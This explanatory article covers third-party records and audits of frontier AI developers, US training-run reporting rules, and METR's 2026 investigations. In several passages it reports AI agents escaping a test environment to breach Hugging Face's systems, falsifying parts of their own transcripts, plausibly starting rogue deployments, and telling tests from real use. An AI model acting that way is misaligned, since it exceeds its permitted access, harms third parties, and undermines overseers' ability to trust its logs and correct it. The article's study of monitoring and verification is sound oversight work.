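# Independent third-party records of frontier AI activity and their use in governance

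## What an independent record of AI activity is

A third-party record of AI activity is evidence of what an AI company did, created or checked by someone outside the company. The subject mostly concerns frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nearly everything the public knows about how these companies build and use their models comes from the companies themselves, through the "system cards" they publish alongside new models, their blog posts and their executives' interviews. Such an account is a self-report if nobody outside the company has checked it.

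Readers cannot tell an accurate self-report from a careless or dishonest one, yet governments, customers and insurers increasingly want to base large decisions on these reports. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require some reporting by law. Researchers have proposed going further, with audits (outside checks of a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard), tamper-resistant logs, and chips that record how many calculations they perform. Critics worry that the burden would slow useful work.

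### What each stage of a model's life leaves behind

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, computers run huge quantities of text and other data through the model and adjust the weights when its output is wrong. Further training, called post-training, then refines the general model for particular tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

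Training leaves extensive records: the settings the engineers chose, the data and the order in which it was used, snapshots of the weights saved during training, and logs of which chips ran and for how long. One can work out the training compute from these logs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

Developers test a model during training and again before release. They keep the questions, the scoring rules, the results and often the transcripts, which are stored records of what the model read, wrote and did during each run. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so even a complete and honest record of good behaviour under test may be a poor guide to how a model behaves later.

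Internal use means a developer's use of its own models in its research and operations, including models it has not released. It can start before a model is finished. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of that model's development. The paper focuses on models that do privileged work, such as generating training data or maintaining the infrastructure on which the next model depends. It recommends that developers disclose how long these models work without human steering (seconds, hours, days), what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and which staff have access. It also recommends a simple report of how a company divided its computing power among uses. Such answers would be drawn from transcripts,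 code-review histories and access lists.

Releasing a model adds other kinds of records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists what an outside auditor might ask to see, including approval emails, escalation threads, decision logs and board minutes as well as computing records and system logs. A test log contains the score, but a decision record such as board minutes is needed to establish whether anyone with the power to delay the launch had seen it. User complaints and incident files accumulate after release. An incident report notifies an authority that a model caused serious harm, and some regimes also require reports of near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

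All of this information goes out of date. A company can change how a product behaves without changing the model's weights, by loosening a filter or connecting a new tool. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. A test result therefore needs a date and a description of the exact setup, or people may rely on it after the system has changed.

### Four questions to ask of any record

Most of this evidence originates inside the company, so "independent" is often too broad a description. Four questions make it more precise: who made the record, who checked it, who holds it, and who may read it.

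Who produced a record is a separate question from who holds it, who has checked it, and who may read it. A developer might file a figure with a government agency where nobody examines it. The developer can no longer quietly revise the number, because the agency has a copy, but the figure is still a self-report. A cloud company's bill for chip time is a third-party record from the moment the company issues it, even if no auditor ever looks at it and the public may not read it. Secrecy limits how many people can use a record, but it does not make the record less independent.

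An investigation described as "independent" can still be tightly limited. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the terms of the outside investigation that followed. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report before the public read it. Outsiders both made the record and checked it, but within limits that OpenAI helped set. This is much better than a press release, but well short of what most people would expect from an "independent investigation".

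The second question, who checked it, also involves what access and resources the checker had. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits while varying the auditor's access to a model's internals, number of queries and computing capacity. More queries and computing capacity helped more than deeper access when the auditor was estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. But access to the internals was decisive for catching a developer that had passed off the response to one input as the response to another. Both experiments used small classifiers that the researchers trained themselves, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to frontier systems. Still, a checker who suspects doctored evidence probably needs deeper access than one who only wants a better measurement. This is part of the case for embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a developer with access close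 to that of an employee.

### How a claim about a training run becomes a checked record

Suppose a company reports that it trained its new model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is conveniently just under 10²⁶, the level above which a US executive order once required developers to report, as *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes. So far, the figure is a self-report.

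An auditor would start by asking where it came from. Suppose the company answers that it used 30,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40% of full speed for about 87 days, or 7.5 million seconds. Then:

30,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,500,000 = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The arithmetic is correct, and the auditor can now check each number in it. Suppose that, according to the cluster's logs, the same chips were busy on the same project for 110 days. At the same speed, that gives about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is over the threshold. The extra 23 days may have an innocent explanation, such as a failed first attempt or post-training that the company did not think it had to include. But the auditor cannot settle the matter without a rule for what counts, so an audit needs a stated standard as well as logs.

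How much an auditor verifies depends on the engagement. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they estimate would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, auditors take most company statements at face value, probably including those about computing use. At the second, auditors see computing records and samples of the training logs. Auditors would expect to detect an undisclosed major training run only at the third level, where they have continuous access over several years. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the third level very difficult and the fourth, which is meant to defeat deliberate deception, infeasible.

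Logs can also be false. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) explains why it is impractical for a checker to test them by repeating the whole training run with the company's settings, data and snapshots. Repeating the run would take as much computing as the original. Tiny hardware variations make otherwise identical runs produce different results, so an honest company could fail the test. A dishonest company might also construct a fake history that ends in exactly the right weights.

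The usual proposal is to repeat only a few pieces of the computation. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes retraining a small subset of the segments between saved snapshots and running checks that need less computation on the rest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) places the partial re-run at a data centre that both sides trust, which would let a checker examine the details without publishing them. Sampling is more likely to detect cheating when more steps are falsified. If a checker replays each training step with a probability of 1% and the developer has falsified 500 steps, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, compared with 99% if the developer has falsified only one.

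Liu and Sharma (2026) try to close that gap in *Training Witnesses*. Their software records a compact mathematical fingerprint of the weights at every training step in a signed log that accepts new entries but no edits. A checker then replays occasional steps. They designed the fingerprint so that anyone tampering with the weights must either disturb it or alter so many weights that a replay is more likely to expose the change. On a model with about 2 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. However, they built the method to prove which data went into a model. Using it to confirm a compute figure would be a natural extension, because a verified list of steps also shows how many there were. They tested it only on models of 100 million to 2 billion weights, which are tiny by frontier standards.

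| Version of the invented figure | Who made it | Who checked it | Who holds it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a system card | Developer | Nobody | Developer | Anyone |
| In a filing that nobody examines | Developer | Nobody | Developer and agency | Agency staff |
| Compared with logs in an audit | Developer | Auditor | Developer and auditor | Board, perhaps a regulator; the public gets a summary |
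| Backed by replayed steps | Developer | Operator of a trusted data centre | Developer and data centre | The parties to the agreement |

None of these checks rules out a second cluster that the company never mentioned. Replaying steps confirms only the run that the developer declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes a way to collect raw evidence of computing use, does not cover undeclared computers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a different approach, in which each processor would attach a verifiable receipt for the work behind every intermediate result. A checker could add up the receipts from the random starting weights to the finished model. The total would accompany the model wherever the company had trained it, but only if the company had used processors built to issue receipts.

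### An early list of what to report

Governments might want many kinds of information besides compute figures. Kolt and nine colleagues drew up one of the earlier systematic lists in 2024. Three of the ten did the work at Google DeepMind. The group noted that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms, held more than 2,000 reports but covered only tangible harms from systems already in use, not near misses or risks that developers could foresee.

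They sorted the missing information into three categories. "Development and deployment" covers the technical details of existing systems, current and upcoming training runs (including their compute and data), and the uses a developer expects for its models. Only governments would receive this information, since competitors could exploit it. "Risks and harms" includes safety test results, incidents, near misses, and evidence of dangerous capabilities such as deception or help with weapons. "Mitigations" covers technical safeguards, security standards, and screening of staff and customers, as well as cases where these failed or the company did not adopt them. Governments, other developers, and independent experts would all receive the information on risks and mitigations, but a developer would have to contribute its own reports to see anyone else's.

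Kolt and colleagues admit that the borders are blurry. A method for making a model follow instructions reliably is both a safeguard and a commercial advantage, so it is unclear whether rivals should see it. The larger gap is in how to check the reports. Kolt and colleagues worked out in some detail who should write and read them. They also listed misreporting as a danger and suggested that legal penalties and regulator-approved auditors could help, but did not develop the point much further. They mainly described a better system of self-reports, and most of the later work on audits and verifiable logs is an attempt to add the missing checks.

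### The evidence dilemma

The main argument for such records starts from the fact that developers know far more about their models than governments do and, as Bengio and colleagues observe, have incentives to keep important information proprietary. This gap has already hampered regulators. Kolt and colleagues recall that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models at all, though today's leading systems are built on these general-purpose models.

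Meanwhile, the technology keeps advancing. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, describes the resulting "evidence dilemma", a term that Bengio and colleagues had used in February. Governments that act early, on thin evidence, may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for solid evidence, the harm may come first. The report favours an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies have the power to check.

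Records would ease the dilemma by giving officials some of the evidence earlier. A near-miss report reaches an official before anyone is hurt, and notice of an upcoming training run arrives before the model exists. Checking the records matters because an official who acts early has little else to go on, and a wrong figure can do more harm than having none.

A serious objection is that the most important claims may not be checkable yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that discussion of auditing has run ahead of the science. Companies do not generally make structured claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise notes that many properties of frontier models are hard to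 verify directly, even for the people who built them. The training-run example is an easier case because a FLOP count is a number. For a claim like "this model will not deceive its operators", an outsider can confirm which tests the developer ran and what the results were, but interpreting those results still takes a lot of judgement. The objection therefore limits what a checked record can prove, but it is hardly a reason to leave the tests unchecked.

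These records are meant to inform control decisions, which are decisions by a company, regulator or court to allow, limit, delay or stop the training, internal use or release of a model. *Check Before Launch*, a memo from Third Way, a Washington think tank that wants mandatory vetting, describes two such decisions: the US government put export restrictions on an Anthropic model, then lifted them without explaining why or outlining what had changed to make the model safe. A record can't restrain a company by itself, because the company can go on training or releasing a model even when a regulator has an accurate account of the danger. Someone with the authority to intervene has to read the record, compare it with a standard and act, which is why Brundage and colleagues treat evidence as only one of three requirements, alongside safety standards and incentives to follow them.

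## The US rule on reporting large training runs, 2023 to 2025

The US government tried to collect records of this kind between 2023 and 2025. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on their largest training runs. The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the auditor's example above comes from that order. The reporting requirement ended just under a year after the first demand for information, and the companies wrote all of the reports themselves.

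### What companies had to report

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over US industry for national defence. The Act lets the president require reports, inspect a company's records and premises, and take sworn testimony, as the Commerce Department explained in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal. Because the Act concerns national defence, Commerce gave defence reasons for its questions. It wanted to know whether military suppliers could get the best models, whether the models were reliable and secure enough to build into equipment, and what an adversary could do with them.

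The duty applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order (Federal Register, 2023) defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well at seriously dangerous tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological or other weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its public version had safeguards against such uses.

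These companies had to tell the government about current and planned training and how they protected it from attack. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them. They had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things, and describe what they had done in response. Until the government issued testing guidance, the results had to include those of any tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

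Nobody can be sure before training whether a model will turn out to be dangerous, so the order used size to decide who had to report. Until Commerce set its own conditions, the duty covered:

- any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10²³ operations
- any cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second and network links faster than 100 gigabits per second

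Another part of the order concerned foreign customers of US cloud companies.

### How quickly a company reaches the threshold

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each with a theoretical maximum of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose each manages 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Then:

100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

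10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2,500,000 seconds, or about 29 days

The theoretical maximum of the same 100,000 chips is 10²⁰ operations per second, the cluster threshold. A company whose cluster just met that threshold could therefore complete a reportable training run in a month. A company with 25,000 chips would be well under the threshold but could still pass 10²⁶ operations in about 116 days.

| Chips, at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each | Time to reach 10²⁶ (general models) | Time to reach 10²³ (biological data) |
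|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 42 minutes |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 7 hours |
| 100 | 79 years | 29 days |

Almost no one could train a model large enough to reach the general threshold. In September 2024, Commerce wrote in the Federal Register that this threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, and a well-funded university laboratory could reach it.

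Whether a run must be reported also depends on how operations are counted. Chips mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. Commerce specified that this counts as two operations, in line with industry practice. A company that counted it as one would calculate 6 × 10²⁵ operations for a run that used 1.2 × 10²⁶, and would wrongly conclude that it did not have to report the run.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

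Commerce started with a mandatory survey of companies it believed were developing or planning such models. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls, sent the questions on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline. Three days later, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) announced that the department had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results".

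In September, BIS proposed to turn this one-off survey into a regular duty. Companies would email the bureau by the 15th of January, April, July and October if they were carrying out a training run above 10²⁶ operations, acquiring a cluster above the threshold, or planning to do either within six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to fix incomplete answers and seven days to reply to any request for clarification. After reporting once, a company would have to confirm each quarter that it had nothing new to report, and could stop after seven such confirmations in a row.

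BIS also raised the network speed in the cluster threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. It left models trained on biological data to a separate survey.

BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and estimated their total burden at 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies shared that equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or roughly two weeks of one employee's time each quarter. With only five companies, each would spend 1,000 hours, about half of one person's working year. BIS did not show how it reached the 5,000 hours, and an agency proposing a rule has some reason to make the burden look light. But even if the true total were ten times as high, 15 companies that could afford to train models of this size would each need fewer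 than two full-time employees for the work.

Under the quarterly schedule, a company could finish a large training run before its next notice was due. Suppose a company decided on April 20 to start the 29-day run described above. The run would finish on May 19, but the company's next notice would not be due until July 15. Even if BIS sent its questions that day, the answers would not be due until August 14, nearly three months after training ended. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, raised this problem in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* and asked BIS to request extra reports between quarters. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked for a one-week deadline for reporting unexpected dangerous capabilities in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry 2024).

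### What a threshold on training size misses

Training compute reveals little about what a company does with a model once training is over. If the 100,000 chips ran a finished model for a year at the same speed, they would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, more than twelve times the reporting threshold, but none of those operations would count toward it. This computing is often what matters most, because developers can get better results from the same model by giving it more time to work through a problem or by running thousands of copies at once. The company would have had to report the cluster, but not how it divided the cluster's time between training, customers and its own research.

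The rule was less clear about post-training. BIS defined training to include fine-tuning, so a company could not have escaped the rule by renaming the last stage of training. But the order had applied to any *model* trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while BIS applied its threshold to a single training *run*. If a company used 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the main run and 4 × 10²⁵ on post-training, the model's total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶, but neither run would pass the threshold alone, and BIS did not explain whether to add them together. It is also unclear whether a company should count the operations an older model performs when it writes training data for a new one.

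A larger omission was that nothing obliged BIS to ask how companies used their unreleased models internally. It planned to ask about training, weights and test results, and could have asked about internal use under a catch-all category for other information on safety or national security. The gap was still open in October 2026, when the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

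Any fixed threshold also goes out of date. Chaudhry pointed out that improved methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing, so a dangerous model might one day fall under the threshold. Biden had ordered Commerce to update the thresholds regularly for this reason. Still, a company can estimate its training compute before a run begins, which it can't do for most dangerous capabilities. That makes a compute threshold a reasonable way to decide which companies to question, as long as the questions cover much more than compute.

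### How the government would have checked the reports

The survey collected only self-reports, as the proposed rule would have. BIS planned to check whether answers were complete and to ask for clarification. It did not propose audits, site visits or comparisons with outside data, so a false answer that was complete and plausible would probably have gone unnoticed. The Defense Production Act would have allowed inspections, but BIS did not propose to use that power.

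Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024), a law firm's summary of the rule, says that failing to comply could bring a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is tiny compared with the cost of a frontier model, but the risk of a prison term might worry the employee who signs the form.

Outsiders could not have checked the reports either, because the Act bars the government from publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. Companies had good reasons to want this protection, since the filings would have described their security and future models, but it left practically no one except BIS able to check the reports.

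Several of Chaudhry's suggestions would have given BIS evidence from sources other than the company's own report. He wanted BIS to see the raw data from red-team tests, including results that companies might discard as outliers, and details of the testers' expertise and any financial ties to the company. He also proposed a confidential channel for employees who thought their employer's report was misleading. His most ambitious idea was a national registry of large collections of AI chips. Chipmakers would report big sales and data centres would report what they held, so that BIS could compare both with the developer's own account. If a developer declared 25,000 chips but its supplier had sold it 100,000, BIS would know to ask about the rest. The registry could show only a company's computing capacity, so officials would still need logs to learn how the company had used it.

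### A lighter alternative: the model registry

In the same month as the BIS proposal, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues argued in *AI Model Registries* (2024) that governments should keep a central database of frontier models. They noted that authorities already register drugs, medical devices, nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens, and that the EU requires companies to register any chemical they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. Under their proposal, developers would register a model before its public release and confirm or update the entry twice a year.

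McKernon and colleagues wanted the register to be minimal. It would hold mostly information that developers already had, including a model's size, training data, hardware, security, test results and the compute used in training, retraining and post-training. It would not require licences or impose safety standards, because they thought that safety testing was too immature to support either and that excessive paperwork could slow innovation or even discourage companies from complying. To limit the work further, a developer could group related models into families and keep full entries only for the most capable.

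Under the proposed registry, a developer that failed to register could face a fine set as a percentage of its annual turnover, and business customers would have to confirm that a model was registered before using it. For a large company, these measures would be a far stronger incentive to register than a $10,000 fine. But customers could confirm only that an entry exists, not that it is true. Some of the registries that inspired the proposal go further. US officials, for example, inspect laboratories that register dangerous pathogens, and they run background checks on key staff.

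The biggest difference was timing. BIS would have heard about a training run up to six months before it began, whereas the registry would have received an entry only before the model's public release. A developer could therefore have used a powerful model internally for a year without having to register it.

McKernon and colleagues denied that the register was a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they listed licensing, audits, restrictions on access and mandatory off-switches among the policies it could make possible. A wary company could reasonably read that list as a plan for further regulation.

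### Revocation and what replaced the duty

Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) described the January survey as a pilot. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, another law firm's summary, notes that major developers and computing providers had sent initial responses by September. No public account gives the number of responses or their contents. Since hardly any existing model exceeded the threshold, the responses probably dealt mostly with plans. No known decision to limit or delay a model was based on them.

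President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). A few days later he told officials to review everything the government had done under it (Federal Register, 2025). BIS had not finalised its rule. The reporting system depended on a presidential order, so the next president could end it without a vote in Congress.

No comparable federal duty replaced it for more than a year. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which officials would use classified tests of cyber capabilities, rather than training size, to decide which models to cover. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that developers could then volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs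 Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The order ruled out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence.

The newer scheme could produce better evidence in one respect, because the results of tests that officials run themselves are third-party records, unlike any filing under the 2023 order. But a developer can decline to take part, and outsiders cannot tell what taking part involves. The administration finalised the details in August 2026 but had not published them by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that it was unclear which models the scheme covered. Under the 2023 order, anyone who knew how many chips a training run used, and for how long, could at least work out whether the company had to report it.

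## What outside investigators recorded inside AI companies in 2026

While the federal scheme was still being developed, several AI companies let private evaluators test unreleased models, read internal records and question staff. The most active evaluator was METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do and assesses the risks. Its reports contain some of the most detailed third-party evidence about how developers use AI internally. METR has also been unusually open about how the companies' terms affected what it could publish.

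### The Frontier Risk Report

In February 2026, METR started a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used in their own work. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. METR wanted to know whether these agents could escape their developers' control. It published the results in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers February 16 to March 16.

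Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. Companies often withhold the full text from customers. The companies also gave METR non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR ran its own tests on these models and on public ones, and drew on system cards and other published research.

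METR's test results are third-party records, but a company's description of its own monitoring is still largely a self-report, even when METR publishes it. A METR employee also tried to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring system from the inside, which gave METR some direct evidence of how well it worked.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, it wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. Unlike some earlier agreements, the terms did not give the companies a right to approve the report.

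METR assessed whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", which it defined as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly had all three for small rogue deployments, but could not have made them robust against serious efforts to find and stop them. METR expected that to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026.

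METR made this judgement about the four companies together and tried not to invite comparisons between them. A regulator could therefore use the report to argue that the whole industry needed better monitoring, but not to identify which company's monitoring was worst.

The pilot's terms further weakened the report by letting any company leave without public notice until it had approved the release of its non-public information. A company that disliked its private report could have withdrawn without the public ever knowing it took part, so readers can't tell whether the four named companies were the only ones that started.

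The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, a subjective judgment. It acknowledged that some interesting supporting details had been redacted without mention.

The last problem was that METR depends on good working relationships with companies for much of its access. One reader commented under METR's summary that an evaluator needs this relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR wrote that this dependence had influenced the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and had made it slower to object to redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. Leaving out weak claims is normally good practice, but outsiders cannot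 check how weak these were.

METR still stood by its conclusions. The pressures it described would all have tended to make the report more favorable to the companies. That is a reason to give more weight to the unwelcome part of the finding, that small rogue deployments were plausible, than to the reassuring part.

### When METR disagreed with Anthropic

METR has also reviewed documents in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Automated research is a concern partly because it could speed up the creation of more powerful AI.

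Anthropic shared additional non-public material for METR's review of its risk report. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it kept that judgement in an updated version of the review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR did not claim that the risk was high.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed a separate Anthropic report on whether the same model might sabotage its users or developers. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", though it thought several supporting claims were weak. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about the model's risk, but neither it nor the May review could have informed the decision to release the model,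 because both came afterward.

A third review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), dealt with a capability threshold that Anthropic had chosen as an early warning. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR could question Anthropic's interpretation of its own evidence because it had read a private version of the report and extensive internal data. This would have been much harder with only the public version.

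### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed outside record of 2026 concerns the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, during a test of their hacking ability. On July 29, OpenAI and METR agreed that METR would investigate. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, carried out the investigation, and METR published the findings on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

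The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they noted in their second draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some they had already seen. In total, they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

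To check for gaps between the two sets of data, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. If agents with missing transcripts had written 5% of the messages, about five of the 100 would have been untraceable. From this test, they estimated that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because many transcripts had small gaps, they estimated that they had captured a bit over 90% of the agents' message activity. This was a real check on OpenAI's data, although the company had supplied both sets and some communication had taken place elsewhere.

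#### What the terms left out

OpenAI limited the scope to June 26 through July 13, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later.

The seven agreed questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. The last, included at OpenAI's request, was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators did not examine whether the incident fitted a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. The report is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did during one week in July, but little evidence on whether OpenAI should have prevented the incident.

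OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, so neither its own researchers nor the investigators could query it. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, but they could ask for data and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI had the right to redact the public version of the report, except for the general scope and terms of the work. The private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it.

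#### Using AI to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, the fragments of words that models process. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for a single transcript and about 65 working years for all 1,300.

METR gave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR's agents also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about.

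The agents that read the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. Using another developer's model might have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to let that model process its confidential data. METR's conclusions about the broad course of events are more reliable than its descriptions of individual agents, because a single misread transcript could distort a description of one agent.

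The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, so developers need an independent copy of their logs that the agents cannot access.

#### Whether the terms were too narrow

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) criticizes METR's investigation as constrained by limited access and capacity, and as covering only a narrow range of OpenAI's internal activity. METR largely conceded this by listing the limits itself. It also wrote that it had been aware throughout that a bad experience might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

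The criticism is fair if readers treat the report as a verdict on OpenAI's safety practices. The report is much stronger as an account of what the agents did, and it improved a good deal because OpenAI agreed to supply more data. But OpenAI was free to refuse, and if it had stopped after the first visit, the public report would have been based on fewer than a quarter of the transcripts.

### Placing the two cases on a scale of assurance

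Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance, which they call AI Assurance Levels (AALs), are useful for comparing these cases.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on company statements and assess the company as a whole | The near-term goal for the leading developers |
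| AAL-3 | Use continuous access over several years to find major activity that the company did not disclose | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's Frontier Risk Report belongs near the top of AAL-1, though this placement takes some judgement. METR examined how each company used AI across its operations, which Brundage and colleagues expect at AAL-2, and tested unreleased models itself. But it depended on the companies for much of its information about their monitoring, and any of them could have withdrawn.

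The OpenAI investigation is harder to place on the AAL scale because it examined a narrow question in depth. The raw transcripts and the completeness check bring it close to AAL-2 on what the agents did. As an assessment of OpenAI as a company, it would reach AAL-1 at most, because the safeguards were out of scope and OpenAI chose the dates.

METR measured risk in one case and reconstructed events in the other. Neither case was a full audit, because METR did not check any company's practices against a stated standard. It also did not issue a finding on whether any company had complied with a rule, which a regulator would usually need before ordering a developer to stop something.

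### The case for embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators could fill some of these gaps, because they would already be inside the company when problems appeared. Until recently, outsiders usually tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is right about the timing, though it stands to gain from more access because it tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers.

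Models can also change during training in ways that the finished version may not show. Charnock and colleagues cite research on how often the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model referred to being tested. The rate rose from 2% early in one phase of training to more than 20% later. An evaluator who saw only the final model would have no record of that rise.

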